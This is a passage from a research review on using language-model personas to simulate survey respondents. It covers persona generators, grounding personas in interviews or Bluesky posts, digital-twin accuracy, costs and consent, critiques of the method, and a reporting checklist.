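Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, aim for "support coverage", which means including the full range of possible attitudes, however rare. They built a program that writes new personas for any situation, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". It first places each persona on two or three relevant scales, such as budget and dietary preferences, and then writes the rest of the description.

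An automated search called AlphaEvolve improved the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to the code φ, each new version wrote 25 personas per questionnaire, and Gemma 3 answered as those personas. The search looks for

φ* = argmax E[M(answers of the personas that φ writes)],

where E is the average over questionnaires and M stands for six measures of diversity. Each persona's answers become a point in a space with one dimension per scale, and the measures are:

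- the share of the space that has a persona nearby
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points
- the distance between the two closest personas
- the average distance between personas
- the size of the largest empty region
- the difference from an evenly spread set of points (KL divergence).

On ten questionnaires that the search hadn't used, the best program's personas covered 82% of the space, and the best of four alternatives covered 73%. The team also compared the Big Five answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people. The program's personas covered 62.9% of the human range and Nemotron's covered 51.5%, while a separate group of real people covered 91.1%. Nearly all the program's personas (98%) stayed within the range of human answers.

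The program's personas also matched the distribution of human answers more closely than Nemotron's did. This is surprising because the search rewards an even spread, and real people aren't evenly spread. A likely reason is that the program writes personas that are too spread out, and the model playing them partly offsets this by making their answers more similar. If so, the match may not hold with a different model. The volume measure rose from 0.36 to 0.61 when Qwen 3.5 replaced Gemma, so the same program could produce answers that are too spread out with a model that compresses them less.

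An exact match matters less when personas are used to find design problems. Paglieri and colleagues had sets of 25 personas react to a meal service and to an assistant for people moving to London. The program's personas found 76.9% of the meal service's known problems, including older customers' need to order by landline, and Nemotron's found 70.5%. For the London assistant, the program's personas found 78.9% and Nemotron's found 53.5%, though Nemotron's personas were American. Known problems are those that at least one method found, so the percentages leave out any that every method missed.

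### Grounding personas in real people

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduces Anthology, a method that produces life stories without using data about individuals. A language model responds many times to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself." The model then answers demographic questions as each resulting character, and researchers select the characters who match the target population and give them the survey. This avoids building a person out of a list of traits, but the model still invents the life. Its successor, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), uses several interview questions to get longer stories and has a model check them for consistency.

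Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) base the life stories in *SYNTHIA* on posts from the social network Bluesky. They collected about 170 million posts from 650,000 users, sampled about 3,000 users, and had Gemma 3 write a first-person biography of each. They then matched the personas to the respondents of two Pew surveys and compared the answers. On one survey, Synthia and Anthology were about equally far from the human answers (0.35). On the other, Synthia's distance was 0.38 and Anthology's 0.43. The corresponding human baselines were 0.06 and 0.08, so the difference between the two methods is much smaller than the gap that remains for both.

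Rahimzadeh and colleagues credit the improvement largely to more consistent biographies. A model judge found contradictions in 63% of Anthology's stories and 18% of Synthia's. But the judge agreed with people only 69% of the time, and one of the published contradictions is a person from a wealthy family who wants to help their immigrant parents with living expenses, which is possible. Consistency also can't be enough, because PersonaChat's characters had contradictions in only 4% of cases, yet in a preliminary test they were the furthest from people on the second survey.

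Grounding a biography in posts doesn't stop the model from inventing claims either. The posts supported 58% of the claims in a biography when the model had fewer than 20 posts, and 75% when it had more than 200.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked people directly. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also took surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The team has since rerun the 2024 simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different methods predicted a participant's answer on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans:

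| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulations did not have access to a participant's answers to the questions they had to predict. Predictions based on demographic traits were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

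The original study's best-known result was that interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeat answers. That ratio makes the simulations look better than they are, because predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on the same measure, using the newer figures (59.3/79.5).

Richer information also made the simulated people's answers more varied, raising their standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.87 times the human figure. In the economic games, however, interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions, and the simulated players remained more rational than people.

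Later tests on new topics have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. They ran 19 new studies with participants from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), who had each already answered over 500 questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. People's answers correlated with their twins' at only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.145 for personas with just demographic traits. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

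The results probably differ mostly because the questions differ. Park and colleagues estimate that people directly answered about one in ten of the scored survey questions in their interviews, and that the answers to about four in ten could be inferred. A life story is less informative about someone's views on hiring algorithms, just as it was about their choices in the economic games. Newer models don't seem to fully explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues got no better results with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-4.1.

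*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) asks how many real respondents such twins could replace. The limit depends on the correlation r between people's answers and their twins'. Under a standard formula for combining real and predicted answers, a study with n people can reach at most the precision of

n / (1 − r²)

people, however many twins it adds. With r = 0.20, a study of 1,000 people would be worth about 1,042.

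### What grounding costs

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total, excluding recruitment fees and the second round. Shorter interviews might work nearly as well. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But a random fifth of a two-hour interview covers more topics than a 24-minute interview could, so the saving is probably smaller than this result suggests.

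Paying for interviews doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. To match the target, each of these roughly 24 people would need a weight of 4.6. All the interviews were in English.

Consent also limits what others can do with the data. Participants agreed only to academic use, and the team hasn't released the interviews or the simulations based on them. This protects people who talked about arrests and family troubles, but Peng and colleagues point out that it also prevents outsiders from fully checking the results. Independent checks would be valuable because three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, though they did so after the study was designed and its data collected. Twin-2K-500 is public, but to protect participants, its team can't share the IDs that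 other researchers would need to ask them new questions.

Synthia's source material was free, but the Bluesky users it came from hadn't signed up for a study. Rahimzadeh and colleagues followed Bluesky's terms, removed names and contact details, replaced account identifiers with random codes and limited the data to research. They also released the network of who follows whom. A classifier using only the biographies predicted whether one user followed another with 72% accuracy. This is good evidence that the biographies reflect real people, but it also means someone might be able to identify a few of them.

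### Are these problems solvable?

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists five challenges for these simulations: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy, human-like answers produced by un-humanlike processes, and poor generalization to new situations. Most studies have used only a few of the available remedies, so the paper argues that weak results leave a lot of room for improvement. It recommends simulations for pilot and exploratory studies now, and suggests that wider use may soon be possible.

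Their strongest evidence is a study of 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. A model can do this and still get the size of the effects wrong. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects in the best simulations correlated at 0.92 with the human effects but were typically about five times too large. A researcher could use such a simulation to choose the most promising of several messages, but not to decide how many people to recruit.

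One of their suggestions, asking a model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing a person, already has some support. In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's direct estimates of public opinion were much closer to real surveys than its personas' answers were.

Critics doubt that researchers can correct every problem. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) distinguishes correctable mistakes in how researchers use models from the limits of current models. If simulated behaviour differs systematically from human behaviour, a pattern in a simulated society may come from the model rather than from anything social. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should audit the robustness of these simulations before basing scientific claims on them. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may get better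 at imitating answers, but objects that the point of polling is to ask real people.

In the rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, using interviews and surveys rather than demographic traits alone roughly halved seven of eight known distortions, including exaggerated links between opinions. Training an open model on other participants' data reduced the distortions further, by a median of 69%. But neither method fixed the excessive rationality in the economic games. Newer models also aren't necessarily more varied. Given only demographic traits, the older GPT-4o compressed the variation in people's answers less than Opus 5.5 did.

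### Testing descriptions and responses separately

Even with a better set of descriptions, a model can still play everyone alike. Methods that judge personas by their answers can hide such flaws in the model, because errors in the descriptions can cancel them out. Suppose people average 3.5 on a 5-point scale of agreeableness, and a model makes every persona one point more agreeable than its description. Resampling to match human answers would then favour descriptions that average 2.5. The answers would look right, but the people described would be one point too disagreeable on average, and a model without this bias would play them that way.

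Researchers can test the persona descriptions by comparing their traits with data about the target population before any model plays them. They can test the responses by giving a model real people's records and comparing its answers with those people's own. If real records also produce uniform answers, writing better personas won't make the answers more varied. Prompting methods such as Verbalized Sampling might, but they can't correct who is in the set.

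Peng and colleagues' study serves as a test of responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those the same model gave with no information about the person. They were closest (0.132) to the answers of personas with only demographic traits. Park and colleagues' best simulations did better, matching the real person's answer 73% of the time and the answer the model gave without information about the person 64% of the time.

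### What to report

Batzner and colleagues turned their review into a checklist with six headings. It covers what researchers did but has no standard for how closely personas must resemble people, so the procedure below adds two checks. Suppose a team uses the Korean Nemotron personas to test whether a careers assistant advises men and women equally well.

1. **Application.** Define the task, the ability being tested and the setting. "Personalization" is too vague, while "advice to job-seekers, rated for accuracy by careers advisers" is specific enough to judge.
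2. **Population.** Name the target group, the attributes included and the format of the personas. Here the target is adults looking for work in South Korea, and occupation and education matter more than hobbies.
3. **Data source.** State which dataset and version the personas come from, what the team changed, and which details a language model wrote.
4. **Ecological validity.** Report separately whether the personas match the target group and whether the conversations resemble real use.
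5. **Reproducibility.** Release the full persona set, prompts and code. Of the 63 papers in the review, 70% linked to a code repository.
6. **Generalizability.** Compare the results with those from other persona sets and from no persona, and break them down by group. Disclose funding, limitations, and how the authors' backgrounds may have shaped the design.
7. **Joint distribution.** Compare the combinations that matter for the claim with an official table, and give the number of personas in each. For this team, the share of women in each occupation is essential, because the Korean set has about three times too many women among machine operators.
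8. **Human variation.** Ask real members of the target group some of the same questions. Report the personas' variance as a ratio to the human variance, separately within and between groups, because the total can look right when both are wrong. Repeat some runs to see how much of the variance is noise. A second human sample shows how close a good match should be.
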